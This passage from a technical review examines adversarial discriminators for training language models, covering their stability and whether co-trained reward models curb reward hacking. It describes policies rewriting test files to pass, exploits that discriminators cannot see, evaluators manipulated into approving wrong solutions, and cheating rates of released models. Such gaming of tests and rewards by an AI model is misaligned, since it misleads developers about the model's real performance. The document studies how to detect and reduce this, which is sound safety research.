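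### Keeping the two networks in balance

GAD begins with a warm-up epoch for both networks so that neither starts far ahead of the other. Ye and colleagues removed the warm-up for each network in turn. In a separate test, they replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with cross-entropy, which trains the discriminator to label each answer on its own as real or generated.

| Qwen student | Training | LMSYS | Other sets |
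|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B | GAD without student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B | GAD without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7B | Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 3B | GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B | GAD with cross-entropy | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3B | Fine-tuning only | 47.5 | 46.2 |

Without its own warm-up, the student writes answers that the discriminator can easily tell from GPT-5-Chat's. In the original GAN, this would leave the generator with almost no gradient. GRPO avoids that problem by rescaling the scores within each group, but the rescaling may amplify noise. Once a gold answer scores 5 points above the student's, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of only about 0.007, so the discriminator learns little more. The remaining score differences among the student's eight answers may then be mostly noise.

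The discriminator's warm-up matters more than the student's. Without it, GAD did worse than fine-tuning on both measures, which suggests that an untrained discriminator can undo some of fine-tuning's gains. Removing the student's warm-up lowered the score by 1.1 points on LMSYS but only 0.3 on the other sets, a difference that could easily be chance.

Using cross-entropy removed most of GAD's advantage over fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suggest that a discriminator that judges samples one at a time may separate real from generated ones with a single threshold, so the generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past that threshold. A pairwise comparison instead judges each generated sample against a particular real one. When there are prompts, comparison also means the discriminator doesn't have to learn how scores should vary between prompts.

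Cross-entropy can still work, however, as it does in VARL. VARL also controls the balance between the networks directly. It trains the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, then updates it only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%. This pauses the discriminator's training when it gets too far ahead of the policy and resumes it when the policy catches up.

### Forgetting old faults

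A discriminator trained only on the policy's latest answers may lose the ability to detect faults that the policy has stopped making. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a prompt with three possible responses: a correct answer, a hallucinated one and an unhelpful refusal. If the policy moves from hallucinating to refusing, the discriminator no longer trains on hallucinations. Its score for them can drift upwards, and the policy may start hallucinating again.

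Ma and colleagues address this by adding a pool of 4,096 past comparisons to GAD. Each comparison consists of a prompt, the gold answer and a student answer. At each step:

1. The student writes eight new answers to each prompt, and each forms a comparison with that prompt's gold answer.
2. The discriminator trains on 256 comparisons, half of them new and half drawn at random from the pool.
3. The updated discriminator scores only the new answers, and GRPO updates the student on those scores.
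4. The new comparisons enter the pool and the oldest leave it, so the pool covers about the last 16 steps.

Half of each batch comes from the pool of past comparisons. These replace new comparisons, so the discriminator does no more training than in GAD. The total loss is at least half the loss on past comparisons, so the discriminator can't reach a low loss unless it still handles the old faults.

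The pool also changes the reward, because an ideal discriminator scores an answer by how common it is in the gold source relative to the negatives. In the earlier two-answer example, the ideal score gap is 2.77 when the gold source produces A 80% of the time and the policy produces it 20% of the time. If recent policies produced A half the time, mixing old and new negatives equally reduces the gap to 2.01, which makes the reward less sensitive to a sudden change in the policy.

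But if the policy has just reached 80%, the same pool leaves a gap of 0.77 when it should be zero, and the policy overshoots. Similarly, in the two-number game, if the discriminator responds to the average of the current and previous values of $u$, the distance grows 3.8-fold in ten undamped steps instead of threefold. Replay therefore protects against forgetting but does not damp oscillation. A window of 16 steps probably keeps the extra overshoot small, because the policy changes little in that time.

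Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, with three random seeds each. The pool's average score across four test sets was 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD's, depending on the student and the judge. The pool scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, although these results are not independent. GAD beat fine-tuning by 0.1 to 2.4 points in the same experiments, so for some combinations the pool's gain over GAD was larger than GAD's gain over fine-tuning.

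Just before each of 748 updates in one run, they also measured how often the discriminator scored the gold answer above the student's latest answer.

| Discriminator accuracy | GAD | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest value | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Measurements below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

A value below 0.5 means that the student's answers outscored GPT-5-Chat's more often than not. These dips probably occurred when the student found something the discriminator overrated, since it is unlikely to have overtaken its teacher for only a few steps. They were rare even without the pool, at less than 1% of measurements, so the better chat scores may have another cause, such as small changes in how the discriminator ranks ordinary answers. When both final discriminators scored the same answers, their rankings had an average correlation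 of 0.80. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, each discriminator scored a different student's answers during training, so the steadier accuracy does not show that the discriminator itself was steadier.

RARO gives stronger evidence that forgetting matters. Its critic draws half of its comparisons from a buffer of all the policy's past answers. Cai and colleagues removed this buffer and several other components, one at a time, when training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on DeepMath.

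| Version of RARO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
| Separate networks for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Without the buffer, RARO scored 35.7%, no better than fine-tuning. The critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labeled every comparison a tie. Cai and colleagues infer that the policy had been cycling through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic could no longer detect it.

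Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points. Removing the buffer or the critic's reasoning lowers accuracy by at least twice that much, but the losses from separating the networks or removing the tie option could be due to chance. These standard errors account only for the choice of test problems, and results from a repeated training run might differ by more.

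VARL's discriminator is trained on negatives drawn half from the most recent answers and half from a random sample of all the policy's answers that have passed the verifier. APO trains a new reward model each round, using negatives from only the latest policy. Keeping the negatives from earlier rounds would require almost no extra resources, and researchers could then test over three rounds whether a later policy returns to old faults.

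### When the critic can no longer tell the answers apart

Replay does not help once the policy's answers are as good as the gold ones, but RARO's tie option addresses this case. When a critic that judges one answer at a time can only guess, GRPO treats some of the 16 answers in a group as better than average and others as worse, so training keeps moving the policy at random. If the critic instead declares a tie, all 16 answers earn 0.6, so none is above or below average and the policy does not change.

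RARO's training curves fit this account. When Cai and colleagues had the critic judge answers one at a time, the policy's reward varied much more during training and accuracy fell to 36.9%. The drop in accuracy from removing only the tie option is less certain, for the reason given above.

The tie option can also stop training too early. On mathematics, a tie earns the critic slightly more than guessing, so a weak critic has an incentive to always declare a tie. This happened when Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning. The policy then received a reward of 0.6 for every answer, good or bad, and learned nothing. Even in normal training, the critic declared a tie in about 70% of cases after the first 150 steps. The policy's final accuracy was only 41%, so many of those ties probably involved wrong answers.

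The exact size of the tie rewards seems to matter little. Validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0% when Cai and colleagues varied the critic's tie reward from 0.52 to 0.60 and the policy's from 0.2 to 0.6. However, they chose the critic's loss weight separately for each task. It was equal to the policy's on Countdown, twice the policy's on poetry and eight times the policy's on DeepMath. A developer with a new task would have to find a suitable weight, and would need some outside measure of quality to do so.

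### Reward models that drift over several rounds

In APO the danger develops more slowly, because the reward model trains on the same human pairs and gold answers in every round. How far its scores can drift depends partly on the loss. Training on the raw score gap keeps pushing the scores of gold and policy answers apart, however far apart they already are, and it gave twice the calibration error of the Bradley-Terry loss. Wasserstein GANs use a similar gap but limit how steeply the discriminator's output can change, whereas in this version of APO only the human pairs restrain the scores.

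The Tencent team also tried starting each round from the previous round's reward model instead of the pretrained network. The table compares the two methods on the 4,700 human test pairs.

| Round | Fresh start: accuracy | Fresh start: calibration error | Continued: accuracy | Continued: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.73% | 0.033 | 64.17% | 0.057 |
| 2 | 67.07% | 0.025 | 63.61% | 0.087 |
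| 3 | 67.56% | 0.031 | 64.23% | 0.093 |

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* reports that the continued reward model produced the policy with the highest average score in the second round but failed to align the policy at all in the third. A developer who relied only on the policy's scores after two rounds would have chosen the version that failed in the next round.

The rising calibration error gave some warning, but it can't have caused the failure directly, because these rounds used rejection sampling, which ignores the size of the score differences. Accuracy on the human pairs did not fall in the third round either. The reward model had most likely become worse at ranking the policy's new answers, which neither measure tests.

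The adversarial game may not be the only cause of the rise in calibration error. When the Tencent team trained the ordinary reward model further on human pairs alone, its calibration error also rose, from 0.019 to 0.041. Repeated training on the same 20,000 pairs therefore makes a reward model overconfident even without an adversary. Starting the reward model afresh each round avoids this build-up and is practical when there are only three rounds. It would be impractical for GAD, which updates its discriminator at every step.

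### Oscillating on length and style

Length, the example in the two-number game, oscillated similarly in VARL's story-writing experiment. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator whole stories instead of Gemini's short descriptions, the policy's stories swung widely in length during training, and the policy earned less reward from the verifier than with the descriptions.

The descriptions worked by hiding most superficial differences from the discriminator. This also removes most of the pressure to match human stories in length. A developer who wants to keep that pressure could use a fixed penalty for answers outside a chosen length range, which wouldn't keep changing as the discriminator does. The same approach could handle other shallow cues, but the developer has to identify them before choosing the feature map.

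RARO had a similar problem with poetry. The rewards of the 7-billion-parameter policy and its critic oscillated during training, and so did the validation score, although it rose overall. On Countdown and DeepMath, the rewards were steady. Cai and colleagues suggest that the critic may have overfitted to passing quirks in the policy's poems, or that the oscillation may partly reflect several equally good styles of poem. In that second case, moving between styles does little harm to the average poem, but the final policy's style depends on when training stops.

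In both experiments, the oscillation appeared on long answers that no program can check. Most alignment problems are more like poetry and stories than arithmetic in this respect, so the steady curves on Countdown are weak evidence that adversarial training for helpfulness or honesty would also be stable.

### How close training comes to equilibrium

At equilibrium, a discriminator should rank the gold answer first only half the time. In the run that Ma and colleagues measured, GAD's discriminator did so 89% of the time on average, and it would have been above VARL's 80% limit for much of the run. Training was fairly steady but far from equilibrium. GAD's students still wrote longer answers than GPT-5-Chat on LMSYS prompts. An ideal discriminator would detect this difference, and further training should have removed it.

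A policy can still improve a great deal without reaching equilibrium. Developers stop when some outside measure peaks. Ye and colleagues chose GAD's checkpoints mainly by GPT-4o score, and Cai and colleagues chose RARO's by validation score. This is sensible, but the published results therefore show each run near its best and could omit a later decline. When scores oscillate, as they did for poetry, the choice of best checkpoint also depends partly on luck.

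Some declines in performance are unrelated to the adversarial game. On Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter RARO policy improved at first and then got worse, finishing at 49.7%, below the smaller policy's 54.4%. Training with a verifier showed the same pattern, with the larger policy scoring 53.5% and the smaller one 57.7%. Without this comparison, the decline would have looked like a failure of adversarial training. Cai and colleagues suspect the cause is a numerical mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them.

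The largest policy in any of these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and most of the stability tests used models with 7 billion or fewer. A larger policy might find faults in the discriminator faster, or a larger discriminator might correct them faster, so experiments at one size can't predict the balance at another. Damani and colleagues list instability among VARL's limitations despite its additional safeguards, and write that their engineering reduced but did not eliminate it.

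## Does an adapting reward model prevent reward hacking?

Training can be stable even while the policy exploits the discriminator's mistakes. Proponents expect each exploit to be short-lived, because once it becomes common in the policy's answers, it helps the discriminator recognise those answers as the policy's and score them lower.

The log-ratio formula for an ideal discriminator gives the amount by which an exploit's score falls as the policy overuses it. Suppose an exploit appears in one gold answer in 1,000. While the policy uses it at the same rate, answers with the exploit score the same as answers without it. Once half of the policy's answers use it, their score relative to the others is $\ln(0.001/0.5) - \ln(0.999/0.5)$, or −6.9. A frozen reward model would keep giving the exploit its original score. But an adapting reward model lowers the score only after the exploit has spread,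 so adaptation does not stop the policy from finding an exploit and can at best keep it from lasting.

### GAD with a frozen discriminator

Ye and colleagues tested the idea by training a GAD student in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the student on GPT-5-Chat's answers for one epoch, then kept it fixed while they trained a discriminator for two epochs to tell the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's. They then froze the discriminator and used its score as the student's reward. In the second, they trained the student and the discriminator together throughout, as is normal in GAD.

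After about 300 steps, the student with the frozen discriminator was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, out of a maximum of 1,536. GPT-5-Chat's answers to the LMSYS test prompts average 329 tokens. The answers of the student with the co-trained discriminator did not grow in this way. Ye and colleagues describe it as stable over thousands of steps, although their full schedule has only about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up.

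This is good evidence that a discriminator fitted to one version of a student soon stops being a usable reward, but weaker evidence about frozen reward models in general. The frozen discriminator was trained only on comparisons between GPT-5-Chat and a single fine-tuned student, and fine-tuned students write answers about as long as the teacher's. Length was therefore almost useless for identifying who wrote an answer, and the training data didn't show the discriminator how to score a 1,300-token answer. A reward model trained on human comparisons of many models' answers might have lasted longer.

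However, Cooper's results suggest that broad training data would not have been enough. Hong and colleagues trained its reward model on 58,700 solutions from 11 language models, labelled as right or wrong, but when the reward model was frozen, the policy still learned to exploit it around step 120. Retraining the reward model prevented this, but it required solutions that a program had confirmed as correct, which GAD does not have.

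GAD's co-trained students also drifted towards longer answers, though far less. Ye and colleagues chose the checkpoints for their main results partly by answer length, so we can't tell from those results how often answers grow too long. They also don't report a comparable test for exploits that leave length unchanged.

### Cheating on the tests in Countdown-Code

VARL's Countdown-Code experiment uses an exploit that a program can detect with certainty. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, receives a number puzzle, an empty solution file and a file of tests. It should fill in the solution and return the tests unchanged. The reward comes from running whatever tests the policy returns, so the policy can also pass by rewriting them. Damani and colleagues also ran every solution on the original tests, and defined the hacking rate as the difference between the two pass rates.

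The policy was first fine-tuned on example answers written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which cheated. With the returned tests as its only reward, it then learned to cheat almost every time, and its hacking rate stayed above 96% both without a KL penalty and at either of two penalty strengths. Under VARL, hacking rose briefly around step 30, fell back to almost zero and ended at 1%. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a policy rewarded on the original tests.

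Damani and colleagues say the KL penalties failed because a cheating answer can reuse many of the tokens of an honest one. The penalties were also very small. Suppose the fine-tuned policy cheats 10% of the time, cheating always passes, and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Cheating then gets 0.8 more reward on average than an honest attempt. Cheating every time instead of 10% of the time adds about log 10, or 2.3, to the KL divergence, but with the stronger penalty's weight of 0.01, this reduces the reward by only 0.023. A much heavier penalty might have prevented cheating, but would probably also have kept the policy from learning to solve the puzzles.

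The brief rise in hacking is the best evidence that adaptation worked as proponents expect. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator began to classify cheating answers as coming from the policy. But they did not run VARL with a frozen discriminator. Since 90% of the examples did not alter the tests, a discriminator trained once at the start might also have given cheating answers low scores, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of having a discriminator.

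The task also suited a discriminator well, because the cheating was visible in the two files the discriminator received and cheating was rare in the examples. Damani and colleagues caution that their results do not mean VARL will always prevent reward hacking.

### Other reward models that adapt

Researchers have reported similar benefits outside text. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds a co-trained discriminator to the task reward for a model that plays chords in response to live input. The discriminator gives a low score to chords that earn a high task reward through unrealistic shortcuts, while the task reward remains low for realistic chords that don't suit the task. As in VARL, the discriminator supplements another reward.

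Other methods adapt the reward model without gold answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, so its scores can respond as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on groups of the current policy's answers, using a self-supervised objective. Both address distribution shift, but a reward model that learns from its own scores may have no way to correct an error it makes consistently.

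Two results from 2026 suggest that keeping the reward model up to date is not enough. In the first, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used a preference reward model alone, its score kept rising while results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Their method, Dynalize, has a language model read the policy's answers at intervals and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model appears to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. Dynalize allowed longer training and better results, and it still helped after they had retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered.

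*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a method that retrains the reward model on fresh choices between the policy's answers, made by a simulator in place of human raters. It reports that earlier algorithms for this kind of online RLHF "tank" after some number of batches. Its own algorithm avoids the collapse through a small change to how the policy is updated, not the reward model. The earlier algorithms' collapse may have had causes other than reward hacking, but fresh feedback did not prevent it.

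### How an exploit can survive

A discriminator marks an exploit down only as far as the gold answers avoid it. VARL's reward makes this worse, because an exploit that fools the verifier always passes, while an honest attempt often fails. Suppose 10% of the gold answers cheat, as in Countdown-Code, and honest attempts pass with probability $s$. Let $q$ be the share of the policy's passing answers that cheat. With an ideal discriminator, cheating and honest attempts earn the same average reward when

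$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+q} \;=\; s\cdot\frac{0.9}{0.9+(1-q)}$$

If cheating is rarer than this, it earns more than honesty and spreads. If it is more common, it earns less and declines.

| Honest attempts that pass | Passing answers that cheat | All answers that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 24% |
| 60% | 21% | 14% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

An ideal discriminator would therefore have let the policy cheat in 14 to 24% of its answers over the range of accuracy that VARL covered, so developers can't rely on the measured rate of 1%. Removing cheating examples from the gold answers would be safer, because the ideal score for a cheating answer would then be zero.

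Filtering the examples does not help when the discriminator can't detect the fault. If it can't distinguish an exploit from an honest answer, it gives both the same score, and the exploit earns $1/s$ times as much as an honest attempt, or five times as much at a pass rate of 20%. VARL's feature map deliberately removes the policy's written reasoning in both programming tasks, so the discriminator can't detect faults that show only in that reasoning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. Baldo and colleagues also found that habits favoured by the reward model spread into the policy's reasoning, which the reward model does not explicitly score.

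The discriminator cannot detect other faults, such as the invented findings in RAL's grant abstracts, from any text it could receive. Once a discriminator catches an exploit, the policy may also learn to remove only the signs that reveal it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says joint training reduces distribution shift but warns that the policy and its evaluator may "converge on a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking".

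An exploit can also raise the policy's reward until the discriminator catches up. According to Fanconi and colleagues, a discriminator that updates only once per policy step lags behind the policy, which leaves the reward noisy and open to hacking. R-AIRL therefore updates its discriminator several times per policy step. It also limits the size of each token's reward so that one badly overrated token can't dominate an update. R-AIRL replays old answers too, but this doesn't protect against exploits the policy hasn't found yet.

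The last route to reward hacking is a weakness that both networks share. RARO and SGALM use one network in both roles, while GAD and VARL start the discriminator as a copy of the policy's model. If that model can't recognise a certain kind of mistake, the policy may make it and the discriminator may miss it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a failure of self-evaluation in which the policy's reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, but with much longer training the policy learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to incorrect solutions. Its reasoning became formulaic and detached from the problem, and accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

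Unlike RARO's critic, that evaluator was not trained against gold answers, so the comparison is only suggestive. RARO did no better when Cai and colleagues gave the policy and the critic separate networks. But on mathematics the critic was always given the correct final answer, which provided much the same protection as the 1% did. Poetry and advice have no such answer, so a weakness shared by the policy and the critic would be harder to notice.

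### Why the reward no longer reveals hacking

With a frozen reward model, a score of 2 means the same thing at the start of training as at the end. Developers can plot scores against an independent measure of quality to see where the two diverge. In an adversarial game, the reward for an unchanged answer can rise or fall because the discriminator has changed. The table shows four possible states of a VARL policy, using the ideal discriminator in all but the last row.

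| State of training | Pass rate | Average discriminator score | Average reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers that match the gold ones | 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Every answer uses an exploit the discriminator can't see | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Every answer uses a visible exploit found in 10% of gold answers | 100% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0% |
| Honest answers, but the discriminator has noticed a harmless habit | 90% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 90% |

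A policy that solves nothing earns the highest reward, and the most accurate policy earns less than one that is right only 60% of the time. The reward could rise because the policy has improved or because it has found an exploit the discriminator has missed, and it could fall because the discriminator has caught an exploit or has learned to recognise the policy's punctuation. A steady reward is also uninformative, since Cooper's stayed near 0.5 while accuracy improved.

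Developers can recover some of the lost information by saving old discriminators and scoring new answers with them, or by scoring one fixed set of answers with each new discriminator. These comparisons separate changes in the policy from changes in the reward. To learn whether the policy has improved, developers need a measure that neither network trains on, such as the original tests in Countdown-Code.

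*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three ways to detect reward hacking by programming agents: tests the agent never sees, a language model that looks for cheating, and a check for edits to the test files. It also compares the results with human review. The language model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Because human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known, detectable hacks into its tasks, so a program can record with certainty whether an agent used one. This gives exact counts, but only of the planted hacks. A model judge can detect unexpected ones, so the two methods work best together.

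Chat answers and stories have no hidden tests, so the best available measure is to have people compare outputs from different stages of training without knowing which came later. A language-model judge is cheaper, but it is less useful if it also supplied the reward or if developers repeatedly use it to choose checkpoints.

### Use by developers and current rates of hacking

Researchers at Microsoft and Meta have published experiments with GAD and its variants, but no frontier developer appears to have described using an adversarial discriminator to stop reward hacking in a released model. Developers disclose little about their training, so some may use one privately. *training a misaligned reward seeker*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes training a model of the Opus class, a tier of Anthropic's Claude models, in many production environments that were vulnerable to hacking. The researchers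 did this to approximate a training run without their usual precautions. They write that the industry "lacks a general solution to this problem".

But released models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* as of early December 2026 with others that the Bulgarian news site Fakti reports in *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

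| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Some developers have therefore made this kind of cheating rare, though the figures don't show how or whether a discriminator would have helped. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that met 100 of them and behaved as it did in the test would cheat about once. At 4.1%, it would cheat about four times.

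These scenarios measure cheating on tasks, the kind of hacking in Countdown-Code. They would not detect answers that gradually get longer, as in the GAD experiment, or a chat model that had learned to sound more careful than it is.
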